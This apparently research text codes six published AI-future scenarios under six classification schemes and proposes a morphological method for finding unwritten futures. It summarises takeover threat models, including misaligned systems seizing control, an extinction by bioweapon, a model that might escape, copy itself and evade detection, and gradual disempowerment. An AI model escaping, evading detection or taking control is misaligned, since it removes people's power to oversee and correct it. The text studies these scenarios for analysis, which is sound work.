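So far, each scheme has mostly been applied to stories that suit it. A fairer comparison is to code the same futures under six of them: the takeover grid, Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative paths, the accountability tree from *TASRA*, the MIT repository's causal codes, Chin's seven attributes and Tegmark's seven questions.

Three of the futures are familiar: brain in a box (the outer-misaligned version), Production Web and MISTER. The other three are gradual disempowerment, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) and a future in which AI progress levels off.

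### Three more futures

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on human participation. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies have tended to disappear when they ruin the communities that hold them.

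AI could remove this dependence without any system seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that let AI systems decide. Workers lose their wages and, as a result, their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states, and automated security forces are less likely to refuse its orders. AI systems could also sustain an ideology after it stops benefiting any human community.

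Trying to fix one part can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it gains economic power over people just as it stops needing their taxes.

Kulveit and his co-authors describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say over where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers think this could plausibly end in extinction, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

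*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. In January 2027 its latest model triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and over the year its systems become better than people at every task. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, a misaligned system kills everyone with a bioweapon.

TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) outlines the slowdown ending. The United States centralises computing power and brings outside oversight into OpenBrain. Outside researchers join the work, and the company switches to AI designs that preserve a record of their reasoning, so people can catch misalignment as it emerges. The resulting superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials.

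Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the more hopeful slowdown ending from roughly the same starting point. They explain in a footnote that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence of what they expected to happen.

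The levelling-off future is Slow Burn, from GO-Science's 2026 set of scenarios for 2030. AI progress slows, though the systems of 2030 are still much more capable than those of 2026. People limit the tasks and autonomy they give to AI, and AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them. Security is fairly good, and access to AI and international cooperation are in the middle of their scales.

Jedlička points out that the accounts of gradual decline by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and his co-authors both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Slow Burn drops that assumption. A plateau alone wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because progress could stop after AI had become good enough to replace most workers. Slow Burn avoids disempowerment partly because few workers have been or could be replaced by 2030.

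### Thirty-six codes

Each code applies to the complete scenario. If a code would change during the scenario, the last state described decides it. "Not entered" means the future falls outside the scheme's definition of what it sorts. A dagger marks a code that the scheme's creators gave to the story or to the class it belongs to. All other codes are new readings, and another careful coder could dispute several of them.

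The MIT codes give entity, intent and timing, in that order. Chin's attributes are intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. The last column covers only Tegmark's first three questions: whether superintelligence exists, whether humans still exist and who is in control.

| Future | Takeover grid | Causal path | Accountability tree | MIT causal codes | Chin's attributes | Tegmark's questions |
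|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast, one system, outer† | Decisive | Worse than expected | AI, intentional, other | Variable, competent, AI, single-agent, linear, internalized, first-order† | Yes; unspecified; machines |
| Production Web | Slow, many systems, outer† | Neither | Diffusion of responsibility† | AI, other, post-deployment | Unintentional, competent, AI, multi-agent, non-linear, externalized, first-order | Unspecified; unspecified; unspecified |
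| MISTER | Not entered | Accumulative† | Diffusion of responsibility | Other, other, post-deployment | Variable, variable, combination, multi-agent, non-linear, externalized, second-order | No; yes; neither |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow, many systems, other | Neither | Diffusion of responsibility | Other, unintentional, post-deployment | Unintentional, competent, variable, multi-agent, non-linear, internalized, first-order† | Unspecified; unspecified; machines |
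| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | Yes; yes; humans |
| Slow Burn | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | Not entered | No; yes; humans |
| **Futures with a distinct code** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Futures with a residual value** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| **Futures not entered** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A code is distinct if no other future in the table has it, even if the code contains a residual value. "Neither" counts as a residual value, and so does "diffusion of responsibility", which is partly a catch-all. The residual count for Tegmark covers all seven questions, including whether the AI systems are conscious, which none of the six stories settles.

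Only Tegmark's questions cover all six futures and distinguish between them. They can do this because they leave out how each future came about, so extinction by bioweapon and extinction by slow starvation would get the same code.

The other five schemes sort catastrophes or harms, and two of the six futures were unlikely to fit, so these schemes could reasonably score at most four. The MIT codes and Chin's attributes both score four. But the MIT score is less impressive than it looks, because all four of its codes contain "other". If "other" is treated as missing information, the MIT codes clearly separate only brain in a box, coded as intentional, from gradual disempowerment, coded as unintentional.

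The accountability tree does worst because its first question puts three very different stories in the same category. In all three, many companies and governments create the technology, so the coder never reaches the question of what any of them expected.

### The passages that decide the doubtful codes

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest future to place in the takeover grid. It counts as a takeover because AI systems end up directing most of the economy towards goals that are irrelevant to people, but the type of misalignment is less clear. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that society can move away from human interests even if every AI system meets the goals it was given. The problem then lies in the incentives of companies and states, so it is neither outer nor inner misalignment.

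A coder could still argue that profit is a badly chosen training objective and record "outer", the grid's code for the very similar WFLL 1. Gradual disempowerment would then share a code with Production Web, and the grid would have one distinct code instead of three.

MISTER falls outside the grid because AI systems never come to make the most consequential decisions in it. Kasirzadeh attributes the wars that come as the crisis spreads to "nations or non-state actors, driven by desperation or opportunism".

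Neither of her own two values fits Production Web or gradual disempowerment, because an accumulative catastrophe needs a trigger and neither story has one. In Production Web, the harmful change happens so gradually that people struggle to organise against it. In gradual disempowerment, people keep losing influence.

For brain in a box, the code under the accountability tree depends on what the developers expected, which the story doesn't specify. They trained the system on a goal such as maximising production, which suggests they wanted a large and useful effect and points to "worse than expected". However, competition may have encouraged them to skimp on safety. If they knew how dangerous this was, the code should be "willful indifference".

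The story is also silent about whether the takeover happens before or after release, which is why its MIT timing code is "other".

Production Web has different codes for intent under the MIT and Chin schemes. Critch and Russell explain that the automated companies had no incentive to protect people, but they don't say whether the companies' systems foresaw the shortages of water and oxygen. The MIT definition depends on what the entity expected, so the code is "other". Chin uses intent to separate misuse from accidents, and nobody in the story sets out to misuse AI, so the code is "unintentional". A researcher who merged the two "intent" columns would be mixing codes for what an entity expected with codes for whether anyone meant to misuse AI.

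The difference between Production Web and gradual disempowerment under Chin's scheme is also fragile. It depends on entity and reach, and one of the two entity codes is the residual "variable". In this reading, Production Web is externalized because the automated companies trade largely with one another while everyone else loses farmland and water. Chin codes gradual loss of control as internalized, though many of its victims would be bystanders too.

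### One story with many risks

MISTER's MIT code is "other, other, post-deployment", which gives almost no information about the scenario, even though many of its parts are easy to code. Small private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens, which is human and intentional. Trading systems react to each other so quickly that they destabilise markets, which is AI and unintentional. The scenario as a whole gets "other" for entity and intent only because its parts differ on both.

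The accountability tree has a similar problem. On its own, the pathogen would probably count as criminal weaponization, and the companies that resist paying for a basic income might count as willfully indifferent. But the complete story goes under diffusion of responsibility, which doesn't record either the people behind the pathogen or the companies.

Coding only the parts would create a different error. MISTER, named after five kinds of risk, would supply at least five rows to a dataset, while brain in a box would supply one. Even if the collection held one story of each kind, a reader counting rows would conclude that authors write about accumulative catastrophes far more often than decisive ones.

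Chin analyses risks separately but acknowledges that they rarely stay separate. In one example, a race to develop AI leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. This could count as a geopolitical risk or as cyber offence, which differ on six of the seven attributes. A coder would have to keep both sets of codes and note that the race led to the attack.

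### Codes that change partway through

A coder who read only the first half of Production Web would probably call it a good future. Living standards are rising, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Critch and Russell then describe an inflection point that the characters can hardly perceive, after which the companies gradually become harmful.

The rule about coding the last state handles this change, but the story has an open ending. Tegmark's question about control therefore has no single answer. Humans would regain control if the shutdown succeeded, but not if the companies won.

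The scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment" has no announced turning point, but the paper suggests ways to measure the process in the real world, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A coder could choose a threshold in advance, such as half of all major corporate decisions, and record when a story crosses it. But few stories include such figures, so the coder would often have to guess.

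In the slowdown ending, the important change is in the AI itself. Researchers catch misalignment as it emerges, and the final system is aligned with the committee. Coding only the last state would record "aligned" and leave out the earlier misalignment. Someone using the codes to count how often fictional developers discover and correct a misaligned system would miss this story.

Speed can also change within a story. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the flash crash of 2010, in which US share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin calls the crash a precedent for a gradual process because the move to automated trading had taken years. The code for speed therefore depends on whether the coder times that move or the crash itself. It also matters when the coder stops, because what looked like a disaster after ten minutes looked like a recovery after thirty.

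### A good ending in a category for harms

Five of the schemes exclude the slowdown ending on the assumption that it is good. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as the more hopeful of their two endings. But a year later, Rodriguez and Cox wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the scenario ends in either human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power", which would make even the slowdown ending a kind of catastrophe.

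If a coder accepts this, several schemes could apply. Kasirzadeh's definition of an existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, which permanent rule by a small committee might cause. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk includes "severe disruption to the social and political global order". A superintelligence controlled by a few officials would probably meet that condition even if most people's lives improved.

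The accountability tree gives the strangest result. It puts OpenBrain under willful indifference, a category for creators who allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. OpenBrain meets the criteria because it is a unified creator, expects its systems to have a major impact on society, and knows about the danger but doesn't intend to harm anyone. It knows because its safety team has found that the January 2027 model might be able to escape, copy itself and evade detection. OpenBrain would be in the same category as X-corp, which kept postponing changes to its harmful testing system, even though OpenBrain accepted outside oversight and changed how it built its models.

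The tree applies only when AI has caused harm on the scale of a society, so coding this story without first deciding who was harmed would be the coder's mistake rather than a flaw in the tree. Most of the disagreement about this ending concerns what the committee does with its power and whether anyone can remove it, and the tree has no question about either.

The exclusion can look arbitrary under Chin's scheme. Chin illustrates sudden loss of control with a path that matches the race ending of *AI 2027*, from superintelligence through bioweapons and drones to extinction. The race ending therefore receives all seven codes and the other ending receives none, although both involve the same company, rivals and early models. Policymakers would benefit most from comparing the decisions that separate the two endings.

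Slow Burn is a simpler case. Nothing in it comes close to a societal-scale harm, so the five schemes have no place for it.

### What the schemes record

The next table shows which variables each scheme covers. "Yes" means a coder can record the variable separately. "Partly" means the scheme covers only some of the variable or combines it with something else, and "fixed" means every case has the same answer by definition. The entries are also new readings of the schemes.

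| Variable | Takeover grid | Causal path | Accountability tree | MIT causal codes | Chin's attributes and paths | Tegmark's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Fixed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Intent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Speed | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Number of systems | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
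| Misalignment | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Causal path | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reach | Fixed | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Reversibility | Partly | Fixed | No | No | No | No |
| Government response | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Distribution of wealth and power | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| End state | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Partly | Yes |

Some of these answers are generous. The MIT codes get a "yes" for timing even though they only record whether a risk occurs before or after deployment. The takeover grid gets "partly" for reversibility because its wider list of variables includes when and how a takeover becomes irreversible, but sets no fixed values for this.

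No variable has a "yes" in every column. The end state is the only one every scheme addresses in some way, but four schemes fix it in advance as a takeover, an existential catastrophe or some other harm. Chin's paths name a specific consequence, which is always harmful. Only Tegmark's questions let a coder record a good outcome.

Actor and intent are the next most widely shared variables, each used by three schemes. They suit schemes that help people assign responsibility or prevent misuse, but they are less helpful for telling whole futures apart, because most of the six stories involve many actors with different intentions.

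None of the six schemes records how governments respond, although every future except brain in a box describes or at least touches on it. In Production Web, regulators can't understand the companies' records. In MISTER, governments increase surveillance and fail to fund an adequate basic income. In gradual disempowerment, state support leaves people more dependent. The United States takes charge of computing power in the slowdown ending, and countries cooperate moderately in Slow Burn.

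The schemes are little better at recording how wealth and power are distributed. Tegmark's question about control distinguishes human control from machine control, but the answer is the same whether every adult has a vote or nine people decide everything. Wider schemes cover some of this. The MIT repository's domain codes include concentration of power and governance failure, and both GO-Science and Kilian and colleagues have variables for international cooperation.

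*AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario by the *AI 2027* team, shows how much these omissions matter. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the scenario begins with a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The scenario would probably get the same answers as the slowdown ending to Tegmark's first three questions: superintelligence exists, humans exist and humans are in control. It differs mainly in its agreement between governments, wide distribution of power and reversibility, and no scheme in the table has a separate variable for any of these.

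## How codes become a map of gaps

Finding missing futures would require combining variables from several of these schemes, listing every combination and checking which ones have a story. General morphological analysis covers most of these steps. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, credits Zwicky, an astronomer, with pioneering the method and describes how it later spread to futures studies.

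Zwicky (1948) complained in *Halley lecture* that astronomers, by following their individual interests, had left many fruitful areas of their subject unexplored. He wanted to survey all possible solutions to a problem before choosing which to pursue, and he said this had already worked for designing jet engines during the Second World War.

### From variables to a map

Applied to scenarios, the procedure has four steps:

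1. List the variables and the permitted values of each.
2. Form every combination of one value per variable.
3. Compare the values in pairs, and remove every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.
4. Mark each remaining cell that at least one scenario occupies.

The first three steps follow Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015). Ritchey then uses the surviving combinations to explore what-if questions, but searching for gaps requires the fourth step. *Morphological Analysis*, an overview of the method, lists as one benefit that seeing gaps makes people want to invent something to fill them.

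Two formulas describe the result. If the variables have v₁, v₂, …, v_N values:

cells = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

coverage = occupied cells ÷ consistent cells

GO-Science's 2024 scenarios show why the second formula leaves out inconsistent cells. The team started with 32 combinations, kept 13 and chose five, so coverage was 5 ÷ 13 = 38% before they rescored the scenarios on a finer scale. Dividing by 32 would give 16% and count the 19 rejected combinations as gaps.

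The third step therefore matters a great deal, and Ritchey separates three reasons for calling two values incompatible:

- Formal: the concepts contradict each other. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, "only largest cities" contradicted a policy of equal shelter for everyone.
- Empirical: the pair conflicts with what people know about the world. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, for example, though Ritchey adds "yet".
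- Normative: the pair is possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs thought it bad policy to give rescue services specialised equipment without training.

For a map of gaps, only formal contradictions are safe to remove without further thought. An empirical exclusion needs a written reason, because it may not last. Normative exclusions shouldn't remove anything, since a future that people ought to avoid can still happen. Ritchey also uses an intermediate grade for pairs that are unlikely or far-fetched but possible, and a researcher looking for neglected futures should keep those. In *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), he similarly recommends an open mind about combinations that look "just plain weird" at first.

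Newcomers to the method tend to exclude too much. Ritchey warns that people often see a direct conflict between two variables that affect each other only through a third. For instance, AI could be very capable but very little used if a third variable, such as strict laws, kept people from using it. A researcher who ruled out that combination would exclude a plausible future before checking whether anyone had written about it.

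### Ten variables and fifty scenarios

The number of cells grows much faster than anyone can write scenarios. Ten variables with three values each give:

3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells

Fifty scenarios can occupy at most 50 of them:

50 ÷ 59,049 ≈ 0.085%

The other 58,999 cells are empty, and almost none of them deserve attention. Removing inconsistent pairs helps, but perhaps not enough. Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% of combinations usually survive, which would leave roughly 590 to 5,900 cells here. Fifty scenarios would then cover at most 8.5% of the smaller number or 0.85% of the larger. He also notes that models of the long-term future often keep a much larger share, because developments that far ahead are hard to rule out with confidence. The developments in many AI scenarios are hard to rule out for the same reason.

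One remedy is to use fewer variables. Four variables with three values each give 81 cells, and 50 scenarios could fill at most 62% of them. A fifth variable raises the count to 243 cells and lowers that maximum to 21%. A collection of 50 scenarios can therefore support a full map of about four such variables, or fewer if many of the scenarios are similar.

### Checking pairs of values

A researcher who needs all ten variables can look for missing pairs of values and ignore whole cells. The number of pairs of variables is:

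½ × 10 × 9 = 45

Each of the 45 pairs of variables has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 9 = 405 value pairs to check. Every fully coded scenario covers 45 of them, one for each pair of variables. Covering them all therefore takes at least 405 ÷ 45 = 9 scenarios.

Nine scenarios is only a lower bound, and ten variables require more. Nine could cover every value pair only if no pair appeared twice. Each value of a variable would then appear in exactly three scenarios, so each variable would produce nine pairs of scenarios that agree on it. Two scenarios could agree on at most one variable, because agreeing on two would repeat a value pair. There are only 36 pairs among nine scenarios, so they could cover at most 36 ÷ 9 = 4 variables. Still, 50 varied scenarios could plausibly cover all 405 value pairs, so if one is missing, it is worth asking why.

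A missing pair of values is a larger gap than a single empty cell. Each pair belongs to 3⁸ = 6,561 of the 59,049 cells, so if no scenario combines, say, a fast takeoff with close international cooperation, all 6,561 cells with that combination are empty.

Counting pairs of values makes the 14 variables of Kilian and colleagues more manageable. The variables form over 15 million cells but only 981 value pairs, and each future covers 91 of those pairs. The four futures the researchers wrote could cover at most 364 pairs, or 37%. Full coverage would take at least 16 futures, because two of the variables have four values each. Those two variables form 16 value pairs, and each future can cover only one of them.

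Checking values two at a time can miss a gap, though. In the takeover grid, the empty cell is a fast takeover by many inner-misaligned systems. Each pair of those values appears in some story: the flash economy is fast and has many systems, the second version of brain in a box is fast and inner-misaligned, and WFLL 2 has many inner-misaligned systems. Every other pair of values in the grid also has a story, so a pairwise check would find nothing missing.

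The consistency check has the same limitation. Suppose that in one scenario advanced AI arrives in 2030, it comes from a ten-year programme, and the programme began after 2025. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true together. Someone still has to read the whole combination before calling it a gap.

### Why a cell is empty

An empty cell can have four explanations, and they call for different responses.

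| Explanation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The combination is impossible | AI systems have the last word in a story without AI systems | Remove the cell and record why |
| Nobody in the collection has written it | The fast takeover by many inner-misaligned systems | Search more widely before calling it new |
| The texts don't state the value | The soft takeoff story, whose type of misalignment could be either | List every cell the story could occupy |
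| The categories hide it | Production Web, which has no mark for multi-agent risks in the MIT repository's table | Revise the categories and recode the older texts |

Only the second explanation makes the cell a gap. The third is common enough that coverage should be reported as two figures, one counting only the cells that stories definitely fill and the other giving each incompletely coded story a cell of its own where possible.

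Ritchey has a test for categories that are too coarse or too fine. If two neighbouring values get the same consistency judgements throughout the model, they can become one. If a value is too broad to reflect important differences in the other variables, it needs splitting. Merging removes cells that look like gaps only because the scheme separates equivalent values, while splitting can reveal a gap inside a cell that looked full.

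He also adds a value such as "none of the above" or "not relevant" for cases where no ordinary value fits. In a scenario with a single AI system, "not relevant" is the correct answer to whether the systems cooperate, so a coder can count the scenario as occupying a cell. A coder can't do this with a scenario coded "unstated", because it could belong in several cells.

A fifth kind of gap never appears as an empty cell, because the scheme has no variable for it. For example, without a variable for how power is distributed among people, the map can look complete even if no one has written about a future with a working democracy.

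This approach can easily leave out the order of events. Zwicky presented his method as a study of how things coexist rather than of chains of cause and effect. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object that morphological analysis produces an end state but no sequence of events. A future in which governments avoid a disaster by regulating AI could share a cell with one in which they regulate it only after the disaster.

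The program Polyscene generates scenarios as sequences of events. A researcher specifies a starting point, the possible events and a limit on how many can occur, and the program finds the different outcomes they can produce. In one case study, six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program produced only eight scenarios within its limit of five events.

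The other 32,760 combinations may be consistent, but under the program's rules no short sequence of events produces them. A combination can therefore be possible in principle but unreachable by a given date, and which combinations are unreachable depends on the rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that each of the three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026 ends one of the scenarios, but they published after those wars, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. A second case study, on shipping through the Suez Canal, missed the production stops of January 2024.

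### Gaps in the published schemes

The takeover grid comes closest to a usable map of gaps. Its coverage is between 5/8 and 7/8, depending on how a researcher counts the soft takeoff story. The empty cell is a real gap in Clarke and Martin's collection, but it concerns only one kind of catastrophe, and Turchin and Denkenberger had already come close to filling it.

*TASRA*'s tree has almost no gaps because Critch and Russell supplied an example for each of its six leaves. They aimed for full coverage, so the lack of gaps is not evidence of what other authors have neglected. More gaps would appear if a coder asked all five questions about every case, which would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers. Eight of these are contradictory, because expecting a substantial risk to society implies expecting a major impact on it. The six examples could fill at most a quarter of the other 24.

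The MIT repository's counts can reveal neglected topics, such as AI welfare. But a description of a future needs a path and an end state as well as a topic. Stories about AI welfare could end in abolition, permanent exploitation or a compromise, and the repository would record the same topic for all of them. Even a well-covered subdomain could therefore be missing most of its possible futures.

### The nearest studies

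We have found no study that codes a collection of published AI scenarios on shared variables and then maps the cells or value pairs that the scenarios leave empty. One may exist, particularly outside academic journals, but the closest candidates each do something else.

Kilian and colleagues use morphological analysis explicitly, but their data are experts' ratings of separate values, not codes for existing stories. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues started from published work, including *AI 2027* and *TASRA*. They compared the scenarios they selected but didn't search for missing combinations.

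*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 papers that use scenarios to explore the effects of new technology. It examines what researchers wanted from their scenarios and how much they involved other people. This is useful for choosing a method, but the review doesn't code the futures that the scenarios describe.

The best parallel comes from research on climate change. *How digital will the future be?* (Bugeau, 2023) coded 35 scenarios from 14 studies of the future by the digital technologies in them. Every scenario included some digital technology, but none of the studies covering society as a whole included a breakthrough beyond the technologies in use today. This is a gap in a single value, which is simpler and easier to establish than a missing pair or an empty cell. For AI, a sensible first step may be to check whether any value appears in no scenario before counting combinations.

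Assembling the collection would be a large part of the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that most of the forecasting literature it covers appeared on blogs, forums and prediction platforms or as independently published analyses. The paper doesn't attempt a systematic review, though it says one would be valuable, and it deliberately doesn't develop a scenario of lasting stagnation in detail. A collection built from similar sources could easily overrepresent continued progress, and the map would then show gaps that work in other fields had already filled.

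### Three variables for six futures

The variables below don't come from a published scheme, and their codes are new readings of the six test futures. Any two futures must differ on at least one variable for which both texts state a value. Without this rule, a value missing from one text would count as a difference.

| Future | AI progress | Who makes the main decisions at the end | Institutions that can run without people |
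|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Jumps | AI systems | Unstated |
| Production Web | Continues without a jump | Unstated | Companies |
| MISTER | Continues without a jump | Nobody | None |
| Gradual disempowerment | Continues without a jump | AI systems | Companies and governments |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Jumps | People | Unstated |
| Slow Burn | Levels off | People | None |

The first variable is speed, taken from the takeover grid, with a plateau added as an option. The second is Tegmark's question about control, with "nobody" added as an answer for a collapse such as MISTER's. The third comes from the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people because the institutions depend on them. MISTER's "none" is the most debatable code. Automation has eliminated many jobs in that story, but people still run its companies and governments.

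Together, the three variables distinguish all 15 pairs of futures, and none can be dropped. Without AI progress, no stated value would separate brain in a box from gradual disempowerment. Without the question about decisions, brain in a box would match the slowdown ending. Without the question about institutions, Production Web would match gradual disempowerment. A different pair of variables might also distinguish all six futures. A single variable with six values would too, but it would only list the stories.

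The scheme has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. None looks formally contradictory, though some are far-fetched. Three of the 18 codes are "unstated", each for a different future, so only three of the six futures (MISTER, gradual disempowerment and Slow Burn) have a definite cell. Those three cover 3 ÷ 27 = 11% of the cells. Counting one possible cell for each of the other three futures raises coverage to 6 ÷ 27 = 22%.

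There are also 27 value pairs, by coincidence, and the six futures cover 12 of them. Four of the missing pairs combine AI progress with the question of who decides:

- Progress continues without a jump, and people decide. *AI 2040: Plan A* probably belongs here, so this is a gap only in the six test futures.
- Progress jumps, and nobody decides. The fight between several new superintelligent systems that Turchin and Denkenberger describe comes close.
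- Progress levels off, and nobody decides. Vredenburgh's warning about collapse after a technical plateau fits here, but she makes the case in general terms.
- Progress levels off, and AI systems decide. This would be gradual disempowerment after a plateau.

The last two are the most promising places to look for a scenario that no one has written. Scenario writers might overlook them because both contradict the natural assumption that a plateau makes people safe. However, six stories are far too few to show that writers have overlooked them, and a wider search might find both.

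Separating six stories is also a low bar for a scheme meant to cover whole futures. These variables don't record whether the committee in the slowdown ending ever gives up power, or whether most people live well under it. Adding the distribution of power (few or many people) and how most people live compared with today (better, about the same or worse) would give:

27 × 2 × 3 = 162 cells

Fifty scenarios could fill at most 31% of these, and more values would be unstated. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, allows for both people who are richer than today and people who can't afford necessities.

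Recording who acts would add even more cells, because several actors can share responsibility. Ritchey distinguishes variables that allow one value at a time from those that allow several. With four possible actors, a variable of the first kind has four values, but one of the second kind has 15, one for every group of at least one actor. The scheme would grow to 2,430 cells, and 50 scenarios could cover only about 2% of them.

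Without the actors, the remaining five variables have 78 value pairs, and a fully coded scenario covers 10 of them. A collection of 50 scenarios could reasonably cover most of the 78 pairs, so a researcher could investigate each missing pair, first checking whether the texts left a value unstated.
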